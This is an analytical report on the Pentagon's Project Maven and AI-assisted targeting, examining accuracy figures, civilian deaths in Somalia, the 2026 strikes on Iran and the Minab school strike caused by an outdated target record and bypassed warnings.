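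Manson later told NPR that early models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus (Texas Public Radio, *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat*, 2026). Operators became furious and stopped using them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), in her book Manson put the first models' accuracy below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. These figures could be consistent with the 80 percent figure, because for that result the team had a week to tune the algorithm to one place and one type of drone.

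The only direct comparison between Maven and people involves tanks. Soldiers correctly identified them 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Project Maven's AI, which dropped to 30 percent in snow, according to Bloomberg figures from around 2024 that Nordot repeats. It is unclear whether the percentages measure the share of tanks found or the share of labels that were right, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

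Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the model's labels are right and that an analyst judges any label correctly 84 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 labels, he would accept 504 of the 600 right ones and 64 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 11 percent of what he passes on would be wrong. In snow, with 300 right labels and 700 wrong ones, he would accept 252 and 112, and the share of errors would rise to 31 percent. Real results would probably be worse, since the calculation assumes that snow does not hinder the analyst and that the label never sways him. It covers only the first human check, though, and later vetting should catch some of the mistakes.

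Models notice things faster than people do. In one case, American forces were about to strike when a drone operator spotted a farmer crossing the field, and they called off the attack. The operator had taken 40 seconds to notice the farmer. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the team later ran the model on the same video, it needed less than a second. This is the best concrete example of how such software might save civilians. But the team chose a video in which the operator was known to have been slow, and the published accounts do not give the model's false alarm rate on other footage.

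Reports since then contain few numbers. In the March 2026 podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026), Manson said that companies retrained the models overnight on new images after their early trouble in Ukraine. She also said that target recognition had not yet succeeded on the attack drones she investigated, and that algorithms tend to become less accurate over time. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts" since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. This is plausible, because AI has advanced a lot since then, and the 60 percent figure is probably out of date. But in March Manson was still asking for concrete examples of where the algorithms are and aren't reliable.

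### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after December 2017

Somalia was one of the first places where US forces tried Project Maven's models. The project trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country and delivered them in December 2017 to Baledogle, an airbase used by American special forces fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab. Colin Carroll, who led the integration work, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars.

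On 18 November 2026 Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, compared the two years before the models arrived with the two years after. He published the study jointly in The Intercept and, as *Maven's dawn* (2026), on the website of Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm from military action. Bot Mutiny, a website that summarised the full article, gives the numbers:

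| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Strikes increased by a factor of 2.4 and civilian deaths by a factor of 3.2. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The greater number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and a higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19 or so. The second figure is uncertain because one in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is only about nine, and with numbers this small the rise to one in five could easily be chance.

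The data come from Airwars' record of American actions in Somalia since 2007. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars draws on official statements, news reports, photographs, videos, social media posts and internal military documents. It uses broad criteria because the United States has a history of attributing its covert strikes to others. An analysis on Hiiraan Online warned that these criteria could lead to American forces being blamed for strikes by others, and could mislead readers who ignore the caveats.

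An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 civilian deaths for the entire campaign since 2007, counting incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The study counts 104 deaths across two periods that cover only four of those years, so it must include weaker allegations or later revisions. The two periods can still be compared if the same rules apply to both, but reporters may also have paid more attention to Somalia as the bombing increased. The military undercounts, admitting only five civilian deaths in the whole campaign, a figure that few outside observers would accept.

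### What else changed in Somalia

Earlier in 2017, before the models arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules, let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and used more private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without the models. Part of the "before" period also falls under the looser rules. A month-by-month count might show whether the increase more closely follows the rule change or the arrival of the models.

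People also may not have used the models much at first. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, according to Kraus, and Manson writes that "it may as well have been in a closet". With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. Disconnected software could not have contributed to strikes, so December 2017 is a poor date for dividing strikes with AI from strikes without it. The Maven platform also did not exist yet, and early users generally viewed the models' detections in the drone-video software they already had.

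Shabibi's main claim is that no evidence shows that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, despite its advocates' claims that it does. He does not claim that AI caused the extra deaths, though readers of the headline could easily conclude that it did. He names other changes that could explain them, and writes that establishing AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible" because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. He also notes that a rise in strikes is consistent with Project Maven's aim of finding more targets faster.

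That narrower claim is sound, but it proves little about the technology. So many other changes made strikes riskier that deaths could have risen even if the models prevented some. The Somali figures are consistent with the system having caused harm, helped or made no difference, but they are evidence against the claim that AI visibly made the campaign safer. In reply to the study, Palantir called its technology "critical" to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted parts of its statement contain no data.

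Better data may not become available. In March 2026 a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars (2026). Airwars had asked about Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed in an American strike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. The spokesperson's answer is odd, given that Maven records its users' decisions. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia this year but stopped publishing its assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

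### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in Syria. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi's study, which relies on Manson's book for the role of AI, Project Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack.

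The vehicle was a van carrying three men. The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, says they had been working at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home. Both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died. Barakat lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

The Pentagon said the men were enemy combatants who had ignored warning shots. NPR sued for the military's confidential report and published its findings in *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023), the most detailed public account of the strike. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where they had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. The road was unlit, and at 15 miles an hour the driver would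 have had two or three seconds to react.

A pilot thought he saw secondary explosions, which would have suggested weapons on board, but the later report could not establish what he had seen. An official withdrew an early claim that someone had fired from the van. The report's analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any evidence that the men were combatants. CENTCOM told NPR in 2023 that it could find no record of such an annex.

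NPR's article does not mention AI, so the link to Project Maven depends on Manson's reporting. If she is right, the model correctly detected a vehicle on the road, and an accuracy test would count that as a success. The apparent mistake was the human judgement that the men inside were hostile, which a program that detects vehicles could not make or correct.

Shabibi calls the strike an "AI-powered attack", which overstates the AI's role, since people watched the van, fired the warning shots and decided to destroy it. The detection may still have mattered, because it drew attention to a vehicle that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, and the troops then had very little time to find out who was in it. Someone might also have seen the van a few seconds later and reacted the same way. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's investigation but never released the results.

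## The strikes on Iran from February to November 2026

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. By comparison, they carried out 153 strikes in Somalia in the two years after Project Maven's first models arrived there. Officials have said that the Maven Smart System helped US forces strike the targets in Iran, but they have described that help only in general terms.

### Official and company statements about Maven

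On 11 March, the twelfth day of the war, Admiral Brad Cooper of CENTCOM released a video about the campaign. According to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), he said that "advanced AI tools" could cut the time some processes took from hours or days to seconds. He added, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Cooper did not name a system or say which processes he meant. In April, according to The Morung Express's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, he told a Pentagon briefing that he had met teams who used AI "every single day". Cooper ran the war and is well placed to know how AI was used, but his wording could describe anything from summarising reports to choosing targets.

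In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a House subcommittee in May that Maven and a second platform, which manages military data, had "enabled" US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. He wrote that the platforms had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but also that the time needed to synchronise targeting in CENTCOM's region had fallen "from weeks to hours". These statements could describe different tasks, since software can look up coordinates in seconds while several headquarters take hours to agree on a plan, but Stanley did not define either task. He also did not say how many targets Maven found and how many it only displayed.

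The Pentagon also published usage figures, reported in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* (2026). Classified use of Maven rose by 89 percent in a month, and peak daily use of language models rose about 45-fold, to 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that such models read and write). Military staffs clearly used the models heavily, but the token count doesn't show how much of that use was for targeting, because summarising a long supply report takes far more tokens than listing a target's coordinates. The Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from Iran.

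The most specific claim comes from unnamed sources, who told The Washington Post that Maven, with Claude inside it, "suggested hundreds of targets", supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026). Even this account does not attribute all of the first thousand targets to the software, and "suggested" could also mean that Maven picked them out of an existing list. In April the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. Al-Monitor (2026) wrote that "it can be assumed" that Maven played a central role, a sensible assumption that news reports often state as fact.

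Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted on television that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). An article carried by LexisNexis reports that the company also says its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve the targets. The two statements are compatible only if "driven" means something like "sped up". Palantir has a commercial reason to promote AI's role in the operation, but also a legal reason to say that humans make the decisions.

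Commercial AI may also have been used in the campaign outside Maven. Akram-Boshar (2026), in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit*, reports that the administration acknowledged using Grok, the AI of Elon Musk's company, to enable strikes on Iran. The government made this admission while defending Musk's data centre in court, where the admission helped to present the centre as vital to the military.

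### Counting 13,000 targets

The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), published after the April ceasefire, gives the fullest official breakdown of targets. It lists more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets, 1,450 defence-industry targets, 700 mine systems, 600 naval targets, 450 ballistic missile targets and about 800 attack drone targets. These add up to roughly 7,500. The document does not categorise the other 5,500, over 40 percent of the total.

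It is also unclear what counts as one target, which could be a lorry, a building or a whole base. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that US forces carried out more than 800 strikes on the last night before the ceasefire, according to the Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). Yet CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) had already put the total number of targets at "13,000+" on 6 April, and officials gave the same figure on 8 April. Either the total was heavily rounded or many of those strikes hit targets that CENTCOM had already counted.

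The published totals allow a rough calculation of how the pace changed. The 72-hour figure comes from *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours* (Phillips, 2026). The middle two figures come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).

| Point in the war | Total targets struck | Approximate daily average since the previous row |
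|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 72 hours | over 1,700 | 350 |
| Day 13 (12 March) | about 6,000 | 430 |
| Day 29 (28 March) | over 11,000 | 310 |
| Day 38 (6 April) | over 13,000 | 220 |

On the first day, US forces struck a target every 86 seconds on average. Over the whole 38 days, they struck about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. The Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) says the count reached 13,000 after one month, but CENTCOM's total at that point was 11,000.

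CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains most of these changes without mentioning software. After the first day, CENTCOM was probably saving its long-range missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. The pace picked up around the second week because American aircraft could by then fly over much of Iran and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000. It later settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest.

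CSIS also thinks that CENTCOM was adding targets more slowly as its original list ran out, because staff need time to identify a new target, validate it and plan the attack. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in Katrina Manson's book that Maven and language models had raised capacity to 5,000 targets a day. Perhaps Iran did not have that many targets worth bombing. The campaign never came close to that number, and a faster Maven would probably not have raised the daily total much.

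### Strike pace and vetting pace

Dividing a day by a thousand targets gives an average of about 86 seconds between strikes, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. An analyst could have spent a week in 2025 studying a missile base that was bombed in 2026.

Much of the checking of the first day's targets should have happened long before the war. According to CSIS, US forces worked from CENTCOM's "long-standing" target list in the first 24 hours. The U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'* quotes General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describing "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning". Neither source gives the number of the first thousand targets that were on the list, but most likely nearly all of them were.

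Caine later said that about 4,000 of the campaign's 13,000 targets were dynamic. The other 9,000 or so were presumably deliberate, but staff can't have prepared all of those before the war if the original list was running out within two weeks. They must have found and vetted many of them during the campaign, with days or weeks to do it instead of years.

Palantir's account of the planning is harder to believe. In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Sankar said that in the 2003 Iraq war it took 50 to 100 people six months to plan for about 1,000 targets. In this war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day without a day off, that person would have had about five minutes per target, which is too little time to research a military site from scratch. More likely, the planner used Maven to assemble attack plans for targets that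 other people had already researched, in which case Sankar's comparison leaves out most of the labour.

Critics have used an equally doubtful number. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has warned about a system that gives officers 70 seconds to decide on a target. In *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (2026), he cites the Army's earlier goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, "or one decision every 72 seconds". A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds, so the 72 seconds make sense only if 20 people share the work, which was the size of the targeting cell in the Army's exercises. The number describes an exercise goal and is not evidence of how long officers had in Iran.

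His concern fits the dynamic targets better. There were about 105 of them a day, or one every 14 minutes. Several teams could work at once, so this does not show how long each team had either. But on a Council on Foreign Relations panel, *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, Jack Shanahan said that approval of a dynamic target can take "single-digit minutes". Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre. He was confident that a human should have checked every target on the opening day's list as well. He did not know how long the checks took, and he expected that commanders approved many familiar targets after very brief conversations.

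The strike on the school in Minab appears to have been an error involving one of these long-listed targets. Nobody had updated the target's record, although there had been years to do so.

### What small error rates would mean

The Pentagon has not published an error rate for the campaign. Feldstein told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that the figure was either classified or had never been calculated. The following numbers are therefore only an illustration:

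| Assumed share of targets wrongly identified | Wrong targets on the first day (1,000) | Wrong targets in 38 days (13,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 | 13 |
| 1 percent | 10 | 130 |

An error rate of 0.1 percent would be extremely good for any system of people and software, but it would still mean striking 13 misidentified places. To expect fewer than one such mistake in the whole campaign, US forces would have needed an error rate below about 0.008 percent. The number of people killed would depend mostly on what the wrong targets were, since a strike on one occupied school can kill more than a hundred people while strikes on 13 empty sheds might kill nobody.

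The damage on the ground doesn't give a usable error rate. According to Feldstein, The New York Times verified damage to at least 22 schools and 17 healthcare facilities. Those 39 sites equal 0.3 percent of 13,000, but a strike on a correctly identified target can damage the school next door, and Israeli strikes caused some of the damage. There may also be many cases that reporters could not verify. The Iranian Red Crescent counted 763 damaged schools and 316 damaged healthcare facilities.

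If faster software doubles the number of targets and the error rate stays the same, the number of wrong targets also doubles. Whether this happened in Iran depends on how many targets US forces would have struck without Maven. The best-known claim about Maven's effect also depends on that number.

### The claim of a tenfold gain

CSIS called the first day's 1,000 targets "a tenfold increase over what was possible" before Maven. That would mean US forces could previously strike only about 100 targets in a day, but the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests they could strike far more even then.

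Three days into the Iran war, Cooper said its first 24 hours were "nearly double the scale" of the "shock and awe" bombing of 2003, according to the Washington Examiner. That implies the 2003 bombing hit more than 500 targets in a day, 14 years before Project Maven began. "Scale" might refer to aircraft or bombs instead of targets. Still, Cooper was an admiral promoting his own operation, and he had no reason to say it was double the scale if it was really ten times.

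The longer comparison supports the claim even less. Feldstein puts the 2003 war at about 20,000 strikes. Spread over the six weeks before President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat, that is more than 450 a day, compared with 342 targets a day in Iran. Strikes and targets are counted differently, since a large factory may need several bombs, but the difference would have to be enormous for these figures to be consistent with a tenfold gain.

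The claim may be a garbled version of figures in Manson's book, also quoted by Feldstein, that show a rise from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. If those figures count the new targets that staff could find and prepare in a day, the events of 2003 do not contradict them, because planners then had months to build their list. But the first day of strikes on Iran would not be evidence of the increase either, because CENTCOM had built its Iran target list over years.

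Israel's air force struck over 750 targets in the first 24 hours, and CSIS estimates that it accounted for more than half of the 15,000 targets the two countries had struck by day 14. This shows that a campaign can move this fast without Palantir's platform at its centre. It does not show what an air force could do without AI, because Israel has its own AI targeting tools and Shanahan had no doubt that it was using them.

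The evidence that Maven saves labour is better. The exercises and Sankar's story may exaggerate how much, but nobody disputes that it lets a smaller staff handle more targets. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former naval intelligence officer, points out that the software also depends on decades of investment in people and infrastructure.

### The July report of an exhausted list

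On 11 March, President Trump told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left to target" in Iran. US forces had struck about 5,500 targets by then and went on to strike another 7,500.

When the spring bombing ended, officials described Iran's losses as nearly total. Hegseth said on 8 April that US forces had finished "completely destroying" Iran's defence industry. By mid-May, Feldstein was citing intelligence reports that Iran could again use most of its missile sites and launchers, including 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. Trump's estimate of the share of Iranian missiles destroyed fell from 90 percent in late March to 82 percent in mid-May, according to PBS.

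The Pentagon drew up another target list in case the talks failed. EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up New Iran "Hit List"* (2026) reported in May that the list included hardened underground facilities and dispersed mobile launchers, which are much harder to find and destroy than the targets already struck. Automated image analysis may help find launchers in the open but can't detect those inside tunnels.

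Hostilities resumed in July, and US forces bombed the area around the strait for about two weeks. Cooper then advised stopping, according to two sources who told Axios they knew his position (*Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing*, 2026). They said he thought the bombing had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships but had reached the limit of its effectiveness, and that he noted US forces had "mostly exhausted" the designated targets. CENTCOM declined to comment, so the account depends on these two sources. Trump paused the strikes on 24 July.

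The original report concerned only the campaign around the strait, but Newsweek later wrote that the target list for Iran as a whole was exhausted. Cooper also said that 20 percent of the targets designated for Operation Epic Fury remained unstruck. That would be about 3,250 targets if the 13,000 struck were the other 80 percent, or about 2,250 if only the 9,000 deliberate targets count. Cooper suggested a return to major combat operations as one possible way to strike the rest.

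After a short pause, Axios' *U.S. launches fresh airstrikes in Iran* (2026) reported new attacks on 29 July. In August Trump announced what he called "Economic Warfare", and Axios' *Trump's evolving endgame for the Iran war, in 6 quotes* (2026) described a shift towards weakening Iran economically instead of militarily. Iran could still fight back, and on 18 November Rudaw (2026) reported an Iranian claim of a strike on a US base in Kuwait, the first in nearly three months.

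A target list contains only what planners have identified and chosen, so it can run out while the enemy keeps fighting. The total of targets struck also does not fall when Iran repairs something. In July, according to PBS, CENTCOM was again striking command centres, air defence sites and missile and drone launch sites, which were among the categories the White House had counted in April.

### Whether speed brought success

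Feldstein told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, AI targeting systems generate as many potential targets as possible but don't assess whether striking more of them will achieve anything. Shanahan, who directed Project Maven in its early years, similarly questioned "bragging" about a thousand targets a day and suggested that ten might be enough if they were the right ten. In his experience, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of any war. He fears that people will begin to rubber-stamp targets if software can always supply more.

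In ChinaTalk's podcast *Iran*, recorded two weeks into the bombing, Shashank Joshi of The Economist and two other commentators compared CENTCOM's tally to the body counts of the Vietnam War. They argued that Maven can produce huge banks of targets "without a theory of victory".

None of this is unique to AI. The defence analyst John Arquilla argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed "yet again" in Iran, even with AI's help. Just Security quotes American doctrine in which the idea that bombing alone could win wars is described as a belief of early enthusiasts. Former officials in a Newsweek article say that the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do, and they mainly criticise the people who set the aims, although the headline is that AI "betrayed" Trump's war.

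Defenders of the campaign reply that it met its military aims. Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan cites Cooper's claim that it did in the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). Caine defined the aims as destroying Iran's missile and drone capabilities, its navy and its defence industry. He did not include reopening the strait or bringing down the government. By that standard the campaign did well against the navy, sinking about 150 ships by the Pentagon's count. It did less well against the missiles, if the intelligence reports Feldstein cites are right.

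The defenders' best evidence comes from the first days of the war. Caine said on 10 March that Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83 percent since the war began and its ballistic missile attacks by 90 percent. Striking a launcher an hour earlier can stop it from firing, so speed helps here whatever happens later in the war. CSIS agrees that launches fell steeply but suggests that Iran may also have been saving its remaining missiles. Brennan cites the head of Air Force special operations, who said that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Faster warnings protect crews without adding to the number of targets, although Brennan does not attribute this improvement to Maven.

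The defence of Maven's accuracy is weaker. CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but it infers this from how the interface lets people check AI labels, not from a measurement. Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* reports that when the network asked Sankar about the school, he said that only 6 percent of bombs in the Second World War hit their targets. This is an argument for guided bombs and doesn't address whether someone chose the right building.

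Stanley replied more carefully, telling a conference in May that humans and machines both make mistakes on their own and that he wanted each to catch the other's. Shanahan broadly shares that hope and warned against holding machines to a standard that people have never met. But he also wanted the Pentagon to use real data after the war to compare the performance of humans, machines and the two together.

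Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks such checks matter more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. He told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that merely copies existing procedures, he said, can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

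## The strike on the school in Minab

About an hour and a half after the first bombs fell on Tehran on 28 February, American cruise missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. At least 157 people died, most of them children. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings. Public information about the cause comes from anonymous officials, satellite images and outside investigators, and nearly all of it points to a target record that was years out of date. There is much less evidence about what Maven contributed.

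### The school and the base next door

The school's name, Shajareh Tayyebeh, means "good tree". Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), the fullest public reconstruction of the day, reports that more than 30 Iranian schools share the name and serve families tied to the Revolutionary Guard, a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, or to other state institutions. Some of the pupils in Minab were children of officers at the Guard base next door, while others came from local families with no such connection. The building was part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade ago.

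Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) attributes these details to a Bloomberg report from September. The Associated Press places the school and the base inside the same walled compound. Both descriptions can be right if an outer wall surrounds the whole site. In that case, an analyst who looked only at the outline could easily have taken it for a single installation.

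Saturday is a school day in Iran. When news of the bombing in Tehran arrived at about 9:40 a.m., the staff started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many parents had half an hour or less between the first notice and the explosions, according to Airwars's incident record (2026). A teacher who survived said the first missile hit at around 11:16 and the second less than a minute later. An Iranian newspaper put the first at 11:20. A Red Crescent doctor said that the principal had moved a group of children into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit there.

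Most accounts describe two missiles, but Iran's education ministry counted three. The weapons were Tomahawks, long-range cruise missiles that Iran does not have. Tomahawks also struck the base. Amnesty International (2026) found direct hits on the school and 12 other structures, while the Associated Press counted at least five damaged buildings. In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mistake therefore lay in the choice of target, but this does not mean that anyone meant to hit a school.

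### Counting the dead

By the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital thought they had at least 108 bodies. State media reported about 150 dead the next day and 168 soon after. On 3 March the news agency of Iran's judiciary said that at least 110 schoolchildren had died, but its breakdown of 66 boys and 54 girls adds up to 120. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) repeats the figure of at least 110.

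| Source | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | at least 110 |
| Prosecutor of Minab County, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, October | at least 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's total also includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and the unborn child of a pregnant teacher. The UN mission seems to have accepted that total. It attributed at least 178 deaths to the American strikes at Minab and Lamerd, and 22 of those were at Lamerd, which leaves at least 156 at Minab.

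Airwars's figure of 157 is the best available, because its researchers identified every person by name and checked the official list against independent sources. One passage of the same record still gives an older minimum of 152, which excluded people whose deaths Airwars had found only in the official list. The remaining uncertainty is small. Iran's government controlled access to the site and used the deaths for propaganda, but its own prosecutor lowered the count by 12 after forensic work on bodies that relatives often could not recognise. A seven-year-old boy, Makan Nasiri, is still missing.

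Higher figures continue to circulate. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent in July gave the toll as 168 children and 14 adults, but 168 was probably the early total, not the number of children. American officials and politicians have used figures between 165 and 180.

### Denials and leaks

Some people at the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's September report. President Trump said in early March that he thought Iran had done it. He then said he wasn't certain, and later that he would accept the result of the Pentagon's investigation, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Defense Secretary Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. Israel denied any connection to the strike. Reporters could do little to check these statements on the ground because foreign media needed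 Iran's explicit approval to work outside Tehran, according to AFP's *What we know about the strike on an Iran school* (2026).

On 11 March The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike. The article, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), attributed the strike to a targeting mistake made while US forces were attacking the base. The Washington Post (2026) confirmed the main finding with its own two sources, and an official told NPR the same. These reports came within two weeks of the strike, and American officials have not contradicted them on the cause in any later account.

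The government has not formally accepted responsibility. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article openly hostile to the administration, reports that by June Trump was saying, "Mistakes are made. War is nasty." Late that month he told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." The military has gone a little further, saying that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the Guard base, according to Airwars. According to a separate Airwars record, when Admiral Cooper of CENTCOM answered the Times's list of 39 damaged schools and healthcare sites, he denied that an American munition had been involved in "the other 38", meaning every site except Minab.

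### A database entry nobody corrected

CENTCOM officers produced the coordinates for the strike from data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. That data still showed the school as part of the base.

In 2019, an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a system not connected to the main military database, according to Kalinin (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), another summary of Bloomberg's investigation. An American official separately told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough among the agencies and staffs involved. The people who developed targets did not know that the building was a school.

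The DIA runs two databases, the older MIDB and MARS, and its move from MIDB to MARS is behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws and the delay, a DIA spokesperson spoke in general terms about the analysts' thorough work.

The strike would have been easiest to prevent at this point. If somebody had copied the 2019 note into the main database, the school would probably never have reached a target list, and nobody would have had to catch the error in the rush of late February. The failure is awkward for Maven's supporters because Project Maven's leaders had promised to bring scattered data together on one screen. Officials have not said whether the system containing the note was missing from the sources that fed CENTCOM's installation, or whether the note was available somewhere in Maven and nobody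 saw it.

The record had once been correct, but nobody had updated it. No evidence suggests that Iran altered it. Deliberate falsification is a separate danger, but it could also go undetected if planners do not recheck existing entries.

### Warnings before the strike

Planners also had a more general reason to distrust the target list. In July CNN reported, citing three sources, that senior officials had received messages that the intelligence behind the list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that they added the targets to a strike list anyway, shortly before the war. The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026). CNN's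 sources said that bypassing the alerts contributed directly to the strike.

It is unclear whether this platform was Maven or another system that fed it, which affects how far Maven was at fault. Bloomberg's sources said that some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it did not do so for Minab. If the alerts appeared in Maven, the software did at least part of what those staff expected, and officials overrode it. If they appeared elsewhere, Maven may have displayed the target without the warning. The two reports could also describe different kinds of warning. An alert that a file is old only prompts an officer to check it again, while an alert that the building has a playground requires comparing the file with newer evidence.

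An age alert would have worked only if somebody had acted on it. Checking recent satellite images of the site would probably have been enough, given what the 2018 image already showed. But a rule that flags every old file may flag much of a list that took years to build, and officers facing hundreds of identical alerts a few days before a war have a strong incentive to dismiss them all.

### The missing reviewers

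The no-strike list should have protected the school separately. Wes Bryant, who became head of civilian harm assessments at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date. Congress had directed the Pentagon to create the centre in late 2022, and its staff had been updating the list until Hegseth gutted the office. Bryant is not a neutral witness, since he used to work there, but the Minab strike is consistent with his account. If the school was not on the list, Maven would probably have shown no blue outline around it.

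Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. WBUR's *Pentagon assessment finds U.S. at fault for strike on school in Iran* (2026) mentions an earlier ProPublica report, from March, that in 2025 the Pentagon gutted its programme for preventing civilian deaths.

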